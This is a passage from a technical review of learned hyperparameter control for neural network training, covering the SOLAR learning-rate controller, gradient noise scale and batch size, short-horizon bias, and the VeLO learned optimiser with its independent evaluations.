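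The controller also seems to respond to the particular run. Shang and colleagues recorded every correction from one run and replayed them in a second run with a different random seed. In that second run, cosine alone reached 24.41, the replay reached 23.94, and an online controller reached 22.95. The replay gave about a third of the online controller's benefit, whereas Almeida and colleagues found that replaying a schedule kept most of the benefit. The results may differ because SOLAR adjusts each group at every step, while the earlier controller made at most 128 decisions in a practice run and changed settings for the whole network.

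A test with bad base learning rates supports this. When the team doubled the base rate, both the cosine run and the replay diverged, but a frozen SOLAR controller finished at 22.68. It lowered the learning rate in 73% of its actions, compared with 47% at the normal base rate.

### Moving a frozen controller to larger models

For the frozen version, the team trained the controller on five complete runs of the 60-million-weight model. They then fixed its parameters and used it on larger models, where it still computed new actions at every step. Over three runs at 130 million weights, the model's average perplexity was 22.76 with the controller, compared with 24.50 with a tuned cosine schedule.

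GANNO, a rival controller that the team adapted from image networks, reached a perplexity of 24.95 after the same move from 60 to 130 million weights. It had a separate agent for each of 15 parts of the network, and every 50 steps each agent adjusted its learning rate directly instead of correcting a schedule. Beating GANNO by 2.19 points is not much of an achievement, because GANNO did worse than plain cosine. The comparison also depends on how well a competing team adapted GANNO to a new kind of model. It does fit with a test on SOLAR itself, in which perplexity rose from 22.79 to 24.74 when the team made SOLAR choose learning rates directly.

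Using the frozen controller still requires tuning. In the main tests, the team searched for a good base schedule at each network size, and the search took 228 hours at a billion weights. In one experiment they avoided this search by using μP, which sets up networks so that a good learning rate for a narrow network also suits a wider one. The frozen controller then reached 22.68 at 130 million weights, compared with 24.49 for cosine.

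Controllers transferred less well to a different optimiser. One trained with AdamW barely helped a run that used Muon (22.49 against 22.55), although one trained with Muon reached 21.87. Changing the training text mattered less, and the controller kept an advantage of 0.75 points over cosine on a different collection of text.

The online controller's perplexity advantage over the better fixed schedule grew from 3% with 60 million weights to 9% with a billion. This growth may partly reflect shorter training relative to model size, since the smallest model trained on about 23 tokens per weight and the largest on about 13. All of these runs used sequences of only 256 tokens.

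The results can't show what would happen at the size of K2-Horizon's flagship, which is 375 times as large as the biggest model in the table. Large runs can fail in ways that these small ones did not, such as repeated spikes at the same step. The team also tested a model with 3 billion weights, only some of which are used for each token, trained on about 201 billion tokens. Perplexity fell from 10.73 to 10.38, but they ran each method only once.

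### The gradient noise scale

SOLAR adjusts learning rates and leaves the batch size alone. A controller of batch size needs some measure of how much a larger batch would help. The usual one is the gradient noise scale, which Sakip and colleagues write as

φ = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

The numerator is the total gradient variance: the variance of the gradient from one example, summed over all the weights. The denominator is the squared length of the true gradient. (The noise scale in McCandlish and colleagues' learning-rate formula also takes curvature into account, and this is the simpler version that people usually measure.)

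If a network has two weights and a true gradient of (3, 4), the gradient's squared length is 9 + 16 = 25. If the gradients from single examples have variances of 900 and 1,600, the total variance is 2,500 and the noise scale is 2,500 / 25 = 100. Averaging over a batch of 100 examples divides the total variance by 100, leaving 25, so the noise equals the signal (the gradient's squared length).

Sakip and colleagues estimate a batch's efficiency, the progress made per example relative to a batch of one, as (1 + φ) / (B + φ), where B is the batch size and φ is the noise scale. With φ = 100, the efficiency is 0.81 for a batch of 25, about 0.5 for a batch of 100 and 0.2 for a batch of 400. If the gradient later shrinks to half its length while the variance is unchanged, φ rises to 400 and the efficiency of a batch of 100 rises to 0.8. A large batch then wastes much less data, which is why batch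 sizes often grow during a run.

Their system, COPUS, multiplies this efficiency by the number of examples the hardware can process per second and by a correction for the learning rate. It picks the batch size and hardware layout with the highest product. On models with 3 to 32 billion weights, it reached the target loss 3.9% to 8.0% faster on average than the fastest alternative. COPUS uses a formula rather than a learned policy, so a learned controller of batch size would have to outperform it to be worth training.

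The formula has a known flaw in that the factor needed to convert the noise scale into a batch size varies between models and over time. If the estimate is four times too high, setting the batch size equal to it makes the batch four times too large. In a simplified model, accounting for hardware speed reduces that error to a factor of two. A controller would be well suited to learning the right correction from many runs.

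### Why the two settings must change together

The earlier formula for the basic update rule makes the best learning rate proportional to 1 / (1 + N/B), where N is the noise scale and B is the batch size. With N = 100, that factor is 0.2 for a batch of 25 and 0.5 for a batch of 100. If a controller raises the batch from 25 to 100 and doesn't change a well-tuned learning rate, that rate becomes 40% of the best value, so each step uses four times as much data but is much shorter than it could be. If the controller instead cuts the batch from 100 to 25, the learning rate becomes 2.5 times the best value, which is high enough to raise the loss. With AdamW's square-root rule, the mismatch is smaller but still present.

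Letting a controller adjust only one setting can also mislead it. Suppose the learning rate is too high and the loss fluctuates. A larger batch reduces the noise and improves the loss, so the controller is rewarded for choosing large batches. A lower learning rate might have worked equally well with far less data, but the controller could not change the learning rate.

*Adaptive Batch Size and Learning Rate Scheduler for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) adjusts both the learning rate and the batch size during a run, according to the size of the gradient over all the training data. It follows a rule derived from theory and does not learn from past runs. The paper reports tests on a small image classifier, but measuring the full gradient would take far too much computation on a large language model. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) also uses a rule, which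 increases the batch size as a reinforcement-learning system's behaviour becomes more stable.

### Learned control of batch size

Batch size is hard to learn because it is a whole number, so the loss has no gradient with respect to it. *Hyper-Learning for Gradient-Based Batch Size Adaptation* (MacLellan and Dong, 2022) addresses this with a system called Arbiter. A second neural network receives a batch of validation data and proposes several batch sizes, which Arbiter blends into one number. Arbiter uses that number to rescale the features computed near the end of the main network, which gives the validation loss a gradient with respect to the proposal. Arbiter uses this gradient to improve the second network while the main one trains.

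This avoids restarting the run to test each batch size, but the gradient passes through an artificial connection. It measures how the validation loss responds to rescaled features, which may differ from its response to training with another batch size. MacLellan and Dong argue that the substitute is reasonable because the batch size affects the statistics of those features. Arbiter is also not trained on other tasks beforehand, so it is closer to SOLAR's online version than to a meta-trained controller.

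Dai, He and Wang (2025), in *DYNAMIX*, used reinforcement learning for training spread across many machines. After a fixed number of steps, their controller changes each machine's batch size by −100, −25, 0, +25 or +100, within limits of 32 and 1,024. It receives measurements of the network connection, processor use, memory, accuracy and gradient noise. With the basic update rule, the reward is

accuracy + α × (gain in accuracy, if positive) − β × time per step − δ × (log₂ of batch size − 5)

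The last term is zero for a batch of 32 and rises to 5δ for a batch of 1,024. The software measures accuracy on recent training batches, a weaker proxy than validation accuracy, because testing on validation data so often would be too slow.

Dai and colleagues trained a separate controller for each combination of network and optimiser, using 20 practice runs for each. They compared the controlled runs with the best fixed batch size they had found. On 32 machines, the controlled run trained the image classifier VGG16 to 92.6% accuracy in 421 seconds, while the run with a fixed batch size reached 81.3% in 734 seconds. Controllers trained on VGG16 and ResNet-34 also beat fixed batch sizes on larger networks of the same family, VGG19 and ResNet-50. The team did not test transfer between the two families.

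These improvements are large, but the learning rate makes them hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues do not describe adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes, or report tuning it for each fixed batch size. With 32 machines, even the smallest allowed batch gives a total of 1,024 examples per step. A learning rate suited to a smaller total would put the fixed-batch runs at a disadvantage, and part of the controller's advantage may come from compensating for that poorly suited learning rate.

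It is also surprising that the controller reduced the batch size during training, starting from about 400 per machine in two of the three setups and about 250 in the third. The noise scale suggests that batch size should increase instead, and one of the papers that the team cites in support recommends this in its title. The reward may explain the reductions. Once accuracy levels off, the controller can still increase its reward by choosing smaller batches, which reduce the penalties for time and batch size. It could then be raising the reward, which is only a proxy, with little benefit to the final model.

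No published controller appears to learn to set the learning rate and batch size together during language-model pretraining. SOLAR's design suggests one way to try it. The controller could choose the batch size, the software could rescale the base learning rate by the square-root rule, and the controller could then learn corrections to the rescaled rate. Each batch size would at least start with a plausible learning rate, so the rewards would be a better guide to which batch size to use.

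## Short-horizon bias: schedules tuned to the wrong length of training

SOLAR's reward gives hardly any weight to anything more than about 500 steps ahead, and PILOT's covers only the next update. Such rewards are quick to compute, but the loss a few steps from now can be a bad proxy for the loss at the end of a run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) explained why in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. Lowering the learning rate usually reduces the loss at once but slows later progress, so a system rewarded for a low loss a few steps ahead learns to lower the rate too early. They call this short-horizon bias.

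### A valley with one steep side

Wu and colleagues used a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose gradient the optimiser can measure only with random error. Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the loss curve steeply along x and gently along y:

loss = ½(x² + 0.01y²)

Training starts at x = 0 and y = 20, where the loss is 2 and all of it comes from the gentle direction. The measured gradient is x + z along x, where z is noise with mean zero and variance 1, and 0.01y along y. (The original model has noise in every direction, but a little noise along y would barely change the numbers.) With learning rate α, one step gives

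new x = (1 − α)x − αz

new y = (1 − 0.01α)y

After the first step, the average loss is ½[α² + 4(1 − 0.01α)²]. The α² is the noise that the step adds along x, and the rest is the loss still remaining along y. The total is lowest at α = 0.04. After T steps at a constant rate, the average loss is

½[α/(2 − α) × (1 − (1 − α)^2T) + 4(1 − 0.01α)^2T]

For T = 100, this is lowest at about α = 0.84, 21 times the best rate for a single step. The table shows the average loss at three constant rates, each the best for one of the three horizons.

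| Learning rate | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | **1.999** | 1.990 | 1.856 |
| 0.36 | 2.050 | **1.971** | 1.082 |
| 0.84 | 2.319 | 2.052 | **0.732** |

The gap arises because at a high learning rate the noise along x stops growing within a few steps, while progress along y keeps adding up. A run at 0.84 is behind a run at 0.04 for its first 12 steps, so a system that judged the runs only on those steps would reject the higher rate. The best constant rate doesn't keep rising with the horizon, though. Over 1,000 steps it is about 0.24, because a slower run then has time to get close to the bottom.

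Choosing the learning rate at every step to reduce the next step's loss as much as possible helps only a little. The rate stays below 0.08, and the loss after 100 steps is about 1.77. If this greedy rule takes over soon after the start of a run with a rate of 0.84, it cuts the rate to 0.44, then 0.32, then 0.26, and to about 0.12 ten steps later. The loss drops immediately as the noise along x dies down, but progress along y slows to about a seventh of its earlier speed.

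Cutting the rate near the end is still right. Holding it at 1.0 for 90 steps and then using 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/11 brings the loss to 0.36, about half the loss with the best constant rate.

In this model, the bias occurs only when there is both noise and unequal curvature. Wu and colleagues proved that the greedy learning rate is optimal for a run of any length if there is only one direction, or if all directions have the same curvature and noise. Without noise, greedily choosing both the learning rate and the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) is also optimal. Neural network training has both noise and very unequal curvature.

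They also tested a version with 1,000 directions and a run of 250 steps. A schedule optimised for the final loss kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it, and reached a loss of 4.25. The greedy schedule reached 63.86, which was worse than the 42.19 reached by the best fixed settings.

### The same bias in real networks

Wu and colleagues then trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. They used the schedule

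learning rate at step t = α₀ / (1 + t/5000)^β

and chose α₀ and β to minimise the training loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best β differed by more than a factor of 100 between the shortest and longest horizons. To see how much that matters, compare β = 1 with β = 100. At step 1,000, the first schedule still has 83% of its initial learning rate, while the second has about a hundred-millionth.

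In full 20,000-step training runs, the schedule tuned for 100 steps finished with a training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the one tuned for 20,000. The differences in classification error were smaller, and a huge ratio between two tiny losses may not matter much to a researcher. Still, the 100-step schedule left the network severely undertrained, and the 1,000-step schedule gave noticeably worse test error than those tuned for longer training.

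In a second experiment, they adjusted the learning rate and momentum during the run by looking five steps ahead. They tried this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The method soon reduced the learning rate to a very small value, whatever rate it started from, and training then progressed very slowly. A fixed rate chosen by hand did much better.

Using the same batch for all five steps removes the noise from the lookahead. When they tried this, the method chose very large learning rates and training became unstable, because the lookahead no longer included the noise that makes large steps harmful.

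The researchers gave these methods far more computation than would be practical, so that any poor results could be attributed to the objective rather than to an inadequate search. They warn that a badly optimised short-horizon method may do well by getting stuck at a good learning rate, in which case a better search would make the results worse.

### Hypergradient descent

A hypergradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to a hyperparameter. Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, use it to adjust the learning rate after every step. For the basic update rule, their formula is

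new learning rate = old learning rate + β × (current gradient · previous gradient)

The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If the gradients are (2, 1) and then (1, 1), the product is 3, and with β = 0.001 the rate rises by 0.003. When two successive gradients point the same way, the last step was probably too short. If the second gradient is (−1, 1) instead, the product is −1 and the rate falls by 0.001, because the step probably overshot.

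Hypergradient descent is explicitly designed to minimise the expected loss after the next step, so its horizon is 1. In the valley example, a run at a learning rate of 0.84 soon has an average product of successive gradients of about −0.72 along x, because each noisy step tends to be followed by a correction. The steady progress along y contributes only about +0.04. Hypergradient descent would therefore lower the rate until the two balanced, at roughly 0.08.

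Baydin and colleagues nevertheless report good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from a learning rate of 0.001. With the basic update rule, their method raised the rate to between about 0.025 and 0.05, then lowered it towards zero. It beat the same optimiser with the rate fixed at 0.001, but that rate was far too low, so raising it early was enough to do better. With Adam, whose usual rate is already close to 0.001, the larger CIFAR-10 network reached the same validation loss at about the same speed with or without the method.

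A small β also limits the damage because it keeps the learning rate from falling quickly. Micaelli and Storkey (2020), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons*, found that greedy methods often needed slow adjustment and hand-tuned starting values to be competitive. That fits Wu and colleagues' warning about relying on a poor search.

### Longer unrolls and unstable gradients

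The obvious remedy is to score the result at the end of the run. Almeida and colleagues' controller did this with reinforcement learning, but needed up to 244,000 practice runs. A more direct approach is to unroll the run, treating all its weight updates as one long calculation and differentiating the final loss with respect to the hyperparameters. This usually requires storing the intermediate results of every step. According to Micaelli and Storkey, one processor has enough memory for only about 10 steps of training a large network, while a normal CIFAR-10 run takes about 10,000.

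Many methods use truncated unrolls, which split the run into short windows and compute a gradient for each. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, show that this causes short-horizon bias. They started Adam near its best learning rate on MNIST and tuned the rate with windows of different lengths. Short windows lowered the rate away from its best value and made the loss worse. The sum of the short-window gradients tended to point in the opposite direction to the true gradient.

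Long unrolls have a different problem. Along a single direction, a small change to one weight update is multiplied at each later step by

1 − learning rate × curvature

Where the loss curves downwards, the curvature is negative. If it is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1, this factor is 1.1. The change then grows about 14,000-fold over 100 steps, and by a factor of more than 10⁴¹ over 1,000 steps. The gradient with respect to the learning rate contains such products, so it can explode.

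The final loss can also jump when a setting barely changes. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, keeping all the randomness identical. The runs began alike but ended with very different weights. When the final loss varies this erratically, its gradient at one setting is of little use for choosing the next.

To fix this, they smoothed the curve by averaging the loss over small random changes to the learned optimiser's parameters. They estimated the gradient of this average both by differentiating through the run and by comparing the results of perturbed runs. They then combined the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the variances are 1 and 100, the first estimate gets 99% of the weight. In practice, the variances could differ by a factor of 10²⁰, so using the wrong estimate alone would have made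 the gradient too noisy to use.

They also lengthened the unrolls gradually from 50 steps to 10,000. With fixed unrolls of 10 or 100 steps, the learned optimiser trained poorly, and with 1,000 steps the results varied a lot. The approach worked, but training an optimiser for networks with only about 20,000 weights took 128 processors.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) shows that differentiating through a whole training run is now feasible for a small image classifier. On CIFAR-10, its method started from a flat learning rate and matched, but did not beat, a grid search over standard schedules. That is a good result given that it started without a useful schedule.

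### Persistent evolution strategies

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, keep the short windows but remove their bias. Evolution strategies estimate a gradient by trying random changes. For example, one copy of a run gets a slightly higher learning rate and another gets a slightly lower one. If ε is the size of the change and σ² is the variance from which it was drawn, the estimate is

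ε × (loss with +ε − loss with −ε) / (2σ²)

averaged over many pairs. In the truncated version, the copies last for one window, and the next window starts from a common state. Any effect that a change has after its own window is lost.

The persistent version keeps every copy running with its own weights. Each copy gets a new random change in each window, and the method multiplies the window's loss by the sum of that copy's changes so far. If the changes in the first three windows are +0.10, −0.05 and +0.02, the multiplier for the third window is 0.07. The first change therefore still affects the estimate hundreds of windows later, when its benefit may appear. Vicol and colleagues prove that the estimate has no truncation bias for a smoothed version of the total loss.

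They repeated Wu and colleagues' schedule experiment on MNIST with runs of 5,000 steps and windows of 10 or 100. Ordinary evolution strategies settled on a bad schedule, while the persistent version found the right one. It also trained a learned optimiser to a lower loss with windows of only four steps.

This method uses more memory, because every copy needs its own network, and its estimates are noisy. In a toy test with a single parameter, the researchers used 1,000 copies to get a low-noise estimate. On a small language-modelling task, the variance first fell as they divided the run into more windows, then rose in proportion to the number of windows. The settings also change while the copies are partway through their runs, so each copy's weights partly reflect older settings. Making smaller updates to the settings reduces this problem but slows learning.

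### Sharing one setting across many steps

Micaelli and Storkey differentiate through the whole run in the forward direction, keeping a record of how each hyperparameter has affected the weights. The memory needed grows with the number of hyperparameters but not with the length of the run. A separate learning rate for each of 10,000 steps would take too much memory, and the gradient for each would be very noisy.

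They therefore use the same learning rate for W neighbouring steps, which averages W noisy gradients. The cost is that the best gradient may differ between those steps. If it changes by at most d from one step to the next, and c is the largest correlation between the noise at any two steps, they prove that

error with sharing ≤ (1 + c(W − 1))/W × error without sharing + d²(W² − 1)/12

Here "error" means the mean squared error. Suppose it is 0.25 without sharing, the noise is uncorrelated and d is 0.01. Sharing over 20 steps reduces the bound on the error to about 0.016, but sharing over 100 steps raises it again to about 0.086. In a real test with 250 steps, the best W was 50.

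On CIFAR-10, the method learned seven learning rates, one momentum value and one weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights) for runs of about 10,000 steps. It matched the best known settings in 3 hours, while BOHB, the best of the rival search methods, took 60 hours. Hypergradient descent was about as fast but roughly 10 percentage points less accurate. The search ranges were deliberately wide and included many terrible values, so the advantage would probably be smaller for someone who already had a sensible starting point.

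This remedy is attractive for learning a schedule, but it doesn't extend to large learned optimisers. Memory limited the researchers to about 1,000 hyperparameters for this network on one processor. The learned schedule is also fixed, so it cannot adjust if a later run becomes unstable.

### Training loss or validation loss

With a longer horizon, researchers must still choose which loss to measure at the end of it. Metz and colleagues trained one learned optimiser to minimise training loss and another to minimise validation loss. The two differed only in this objective, and both used gradients from training images to update the network.

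The learned optimiser scored on training loss reduced that loss faster than well-tuned conventional methods, but the resulting networks did poorly on test images. The one scored on validation loss reached a lower test loss than the conventional methods within the same time. This makes sense, because memorising the training images improves training loss but not validation loss. The conventional methods included Adam with eight tuned settings, among them learning-rate decay and penalties on large weights.

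Baydin and colleagues computed their hypergradients from training loss, which may be why the Adam version improved training loss on the larger CIFAR-10 network but not validation loss. They note that one could compute the learning-rate update from validation data instead, which would require computing a second gradient at each step.

Changing the score does not remove short-horizon bias. When Vicol and colleagues tuned the MNIST schedule for validation accuracy, truncated evolution strategies still failed and persistent evolution strategies still worked. Validation accuracy has no useful gradient, so most methods that differentiate through the training run could not have optimized it.

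The choice matters most when a network sees the same examples many times. In language-model pretraining, where most text appears only once, the loss on each new batch is close to a validation loss.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The problem also appears in methods that choose training data. In *Less is More*, Das, Patel and colleagues (2026) study methods that adjust the mixture of data sources during a run, and note that two of them, DoGE and PIKE, choose the mixture based only on its effect one step ahead. Their example has a single weight θ and two data sources. Training on the first source moves θ towards 0, which is also the best value on the validation data, and training on the second moves it towards 1.

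If θ starts at −10 and the learning rate is 0.1, a step on the first source moves it to −9 and a step on the second moves it to −8.9. The second step gives the lower validation loss, so a one-step method shifts weight towards the wrong source. Das and colleagues prove that if θ starts far enough away, the share of the right source falls to zero. This example has no noise, so short horizons can mislead even without the mechanism that Wu and colleagues found.

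They also derive how far ahead such a method should look when the loss is bowl-shaped. With noisy gradients, the best horizon grows like √(N log N), where N is the total number of weight updates, so no fixed short horizon is right for every length of run. Increasing a run from 10,000 to a million updates would require a horizon about 12 times as long.

Learned optimisers have the same difficulty. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that meta-training still favours the early part of a run, even with persistent evolution strategies. Their system, ELO, restarts some practice runs from later saved states.

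*Dynamic Learning Rate Scheduling based on Loss Changes Leads to Faster Convergence* (2025) presents GreedyLR, which adjusts the learning rate according to recent changes in the loss. The paper describes its conclusions about long-term training as preliminary, including those about what happens after the rate has decayed a long way. A short-horizon method is most likely to go wrong under these conditions.

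However, looking further ahead does not always improve a choice. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) uses short runs to choose the warmup length for runs of 128,000 steps. Extending the short runs from 20,000 to 64,000 steps did not steadily improve the choice. Most of the change came while the runs were still short.

A schedule can also be tuned for too long a run. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) took checkpoints partway through runs whose cosine schedules had been tuned for large amounts of data. These checkpoints had much higher validation losses than runs tuned to end at that point, partly because the learning rate had not yet decayed.

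That suggests a partial remedy for controllers. In one test on their noisy quadratic, Wu and colleagues ran each trial at a fixed learning rate, then decayed the rate for 50 steps before measuring the loss. Higher rates then scored better. A controller could do the same on a copy of the run, although each decision would require a little extra training.

The remedy that takes the most compute is to search over complete runs. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, did this with more than 10 million runs of a small image classifier and more than a million of a language model with 8 million weights. The best schedules for both networks had a warmup and a gradual decay, and constant rates did worst. Beyond those features, the overall size of the learning rate mattered far more than the shape of the schedule. Keeping the rate too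 low, as a short-horizon controller can, is therefore a more harmful mistake than getting the finer details of the shape wrong.

No published study appears to have varied only the horizon of a controller like SOLAR, so it is unclear how much better SOLAR would do if its reward counted the end of the run.

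## VeLO: a learned optimiser trained with 4,000 TPU-months of computation

SOLAR adjusts the learning rates of a hand-designed optimiser, whereas a learned optimiser computes the weight updates itself. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network to do this. At each step it received the gradient for one weight and output the change to that weight. All the weights shared one network, but each had its own memory, so the optimiser could train networks of different sizes. The researchers trained it on runs of 100 steps. On MNIST it beat Adam and other standard optimisers with tuned learning rates, even on runs of 200 steps or on a network with twice as many hidden units. But it failed when they changed the activation function of the MNIST network (the simple function that each unit applies to its input)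 from a sigmoid to the now more common ReLU.

The obvious remedy was to train optimisers on more varied tasks. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) used about 6,000 tasks, including image classifiers, language models and simple mathematical functions, and ran them on 1,024 processors. Optimisers trained on more of these tasks did much better on new tasks. The final optimiser was slightly better on average than Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task, though the results varied widely between tasks.

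In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) then applied the same approach on a much larger scale at Google. They wanted an optimiser that researchers could use on almost any network without choosing a learning rate or a schedule. Training their "versatile learned optimiser" took about 4,000 TPU-months, the same as running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, say this is about ten times the computation used for GPT-3.

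### How VeLO computes an update

A learned optimiser has to run at every step for every weight, so a large one would slow training too much. VeLO therefore runs a large network once for each tensor (a matrix or vector of weights) and a tiny network for each weight. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the large network runs once per step and the tiny one runs a million times.

The large network is recurrent and has 512 hidden units. It receives statistics of the tensor's recent gradients, indicators of whether the loss has been falling or rising over several timescales, the fraction of the run completed, and a signal that combines information from all the tensors.

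For each tensor, VeLO's large network outputs one number that scales the step size for the whole tensor, and a list of mixing weights. These weights combine the parameters of 256 tiny networks into a single tiny network for that tensor. The large network can therefore change how the tensor's updates are calculated, as well as their size.

The tiny network has two hidden layers of four units each. For each weight, it receives the gradient information that Adam would use, plus running averages over longer and shorter periods, and outputs the direction and size of the weight's change. VeLO also multiplies the change by the overall size of the tensor's weights, so all else being equal, a tensor with weights ten times as large gets updates ten times as large.

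This takes about 46 times as long per weight as the basic update rule. How much it slows a whole run depends on how long the rest of the training takes. Metz and colleagues found that the extra time ranged from almost nothing to twice the training time, and blamed the worst cases mostly on inefficient software.

### What replaces the schedule

The user gives VeLO one number, the total number of steps T. At step t, the large network receives nine values of

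tanh(10 × (t/T − s))

with s ranging from 0.03 to 1.1. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so each value works like a switch that flips as the run passes a certain point. Halfway through a run, the value for s = 0.4 is 0.76 and the value for s = 0.6 is −0.76. These numbers are the same halfway through a run of 1,000 steps or 100,000, so VeLO can learn one pattern for runs of different lengths.

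Metz and colleagues did not program any warmup or decay, but VeLO learned both. In two networks they examined closely, the steps grew quickly at the start, shrank, then grew slowly until near the end, when they shrank again. The slow growth in the middle is not part of any standard schedule. Step sizes also differed by up to a factor of a million, both between tasks and between tensors in the same network. VeLO took smaller steps in larger transformers, an adjustment researchers usually make by hand.

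VeLO also responded to the loss. In one test, the team gave it the validation loss as an input instead of the training loss. When the network began to overfit, VeLO took smaller steps and the overfitting was less severe, although it had never received validation loss during meta-training.

The fixed end point makes it harder to extend a run partway through, as the BLOOM team did. Metz and colleagues tested four ways of extending a finished VeLO run on 620 tasks. Continuing past the planned end was the worst option on 52% of the tasks. Keeping VeLO's memory and giving it the new total number of steps was usually better. In another test, the loss jumped when VeLO took over a network that Adam had partly trained. All of VeLO's practice runs had started from random weights, so it had not been trained to take over a partly trained network.

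### Practice tasks and meta-training

Metz and colleagues generated the practice tasks with software that picked a type of network, a dataset, and details such as depth, width and batch size. The networks included image classifiers, small language models, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and other learned optimisers. The software also predicted how long each task would take so that it could choose fast ones more often.

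It then altered some tasks to make them more varied. One alteration stored each weight at a different scale. For a weight of 2, the software might store 0.2 and multiply it by 10 before using it. The network's output is unchanged, but moving the stored number by 0.01 now moves the weight by 0.1, so the optimiser has to learn different step sizes. Other alterations delayed the gradients by a few steps or reduced the numerical precision.

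The objective was the training loss at the end of the run. Metz and colleagues estimated its gradient with evolution strategies, using complete runs instead of short windows, which avoids short-horizon bias but requires much more computation. Losses on different tasks have different scales, so the researchers rescaled each task's gradient to length 1 before averaging. Gradients of (30, 40) and (0.3, 0.4) would both become (0.6, 0.8), so neither task would dominate the average.

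Although VeLO itself needs no tuning, the team tuned its meta-training by hand while it was running, making the same kinds of intervention that engineers make in large language-model runs. After about 17 days on the smallest tasks, they moved to larger ones because VeLO was becoming too specialised. When training began to diverge on some test tasks, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and doubled the number of tasks in each batch. Later they raised the maximum run length from 20,000 to 200,000 steps because VeLO did badly on long runs. They describe the procedure as "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated", and had the resources for only one full-scale attempt.

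### The original evaluation

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. These tasks resemble the ones VeLO was trained on but use more standard designs. They compared VeLO with 15 hand-designed optimisers, trying 15 learning rates for each optimiser on every task. They also tuned NAdamW, a flexible variant of Adam, with 1,000 combinations of settings per task, including cosine schedules. They ran VeLO once per task.

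To match the loss VeLO reached after 10,000 steps, Adam with its best learning rate needed more than 10,000 steps on every task, more than 40,000 on about half of them, and more than 160,000 on 14%. VeLO also beat heavily tuned NAdamW on over 85% of tasks.

The speed-ups are harder to interpret than the NAdamW result. Suppose Adam reaches a loss of 2.00 after 10,000 steps but does not reach 1.98 until step 40,000. An optimiser that reaches 1.98 in 10,000 steps then counts as four times as fast, although its loss at that point is only 0.02 lower than Adam's. Adam's learning rate also appears to have stayed constant during each run, so an ordinary decay might have provided part of the same gain. NAdamW is the stronger comparison because it had schedules. Both results are measured in steps, and each VeLO step takes longer.

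The team also used six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. For each task, they tuned Adam with 20 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay, plus a warmup and cosine decay. On training loss, VeLO matched or beat the best of the 20 on five tasks. On the sixth, which predicts properties of molecules, it did about as well as the middle of the 20. It also did substantially worse than Adam on validation data for an image classifier, ResNet-50. When the team tried 100 combinations for Adam, VeLO fell behind on translation, where it had beaten all 20. The team thinks the extra tuning explains the change.

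The team reported that VeLO began to fall behind tuned optimisers on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned optimiser called Adafactor, even though VeLO used four times the batch size. It also did worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps. Even a language model with 100 million weights often diverged until the team added weight decay, which gave users another setting to tune.

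### An independent test with different results

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested whether VeLO needs no tuning, finds better solutions and trains faster. They used four MLCommons tasks: predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying images with ResNet-50 (ImageNet) and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG). They compared VeLO with Adam, NAdam, NAdamW and two versions of the basic update rule with momentum, all with fixed default settings.

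Rezk and colleagues tested the claim about tuning by giving one version of VeLO the number of steps that would fit in the time limit and another 75% of that number. Only the full-length version reached the training target on OGBG in time, and only the shorter one did on Criteo. On validation targets, the shorter version was 18% faster on OGBG and 6% faster on ImageNet, but 3% slower on FastMRI. They conclude that the number of steps is a hyperparameter that needs tuning. This seems right for anyone trying to reach a target quickly, but a cosine schedule also has to be given the length of the run, and VeLO still has fewer settings to tune than Adam with a schedule.

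To compare solution quality, they trained every optimiser for the same number of steps. The table shows VeLO's loss and the lowest loss among the other five optimisers.

| Task | Training: VeLO | Training: best other | Validation: VeLO | Validation: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1229 | 0.1220 | 0.1240 | 0.1237 |
| FastMRI | 0.2804 | 0.2692 | 0.2851 | 0.2850 |
| ImageNet | 0.1046 | 0.0470 | 1.5017 | 1.6345 |
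| OGBG | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0522 | 0.0462 |

VeLO had the lowest training loss on one task and the lowest validation loss on another. Several of the other gaps between VeLO and the best optimiser were very small. No rival optimiser was best on every task either, so a researcher who chose one in advance could easily have done worse than with VeLO.

The speed score depended on how long each optimiser took to reach a target. An optimiser that was fastest on all four tasks would score 1, and one that missed every target or was far too slow would score 0.

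| Optimiser | Training, by time | Training, by steps | Validation, by time | Validation, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
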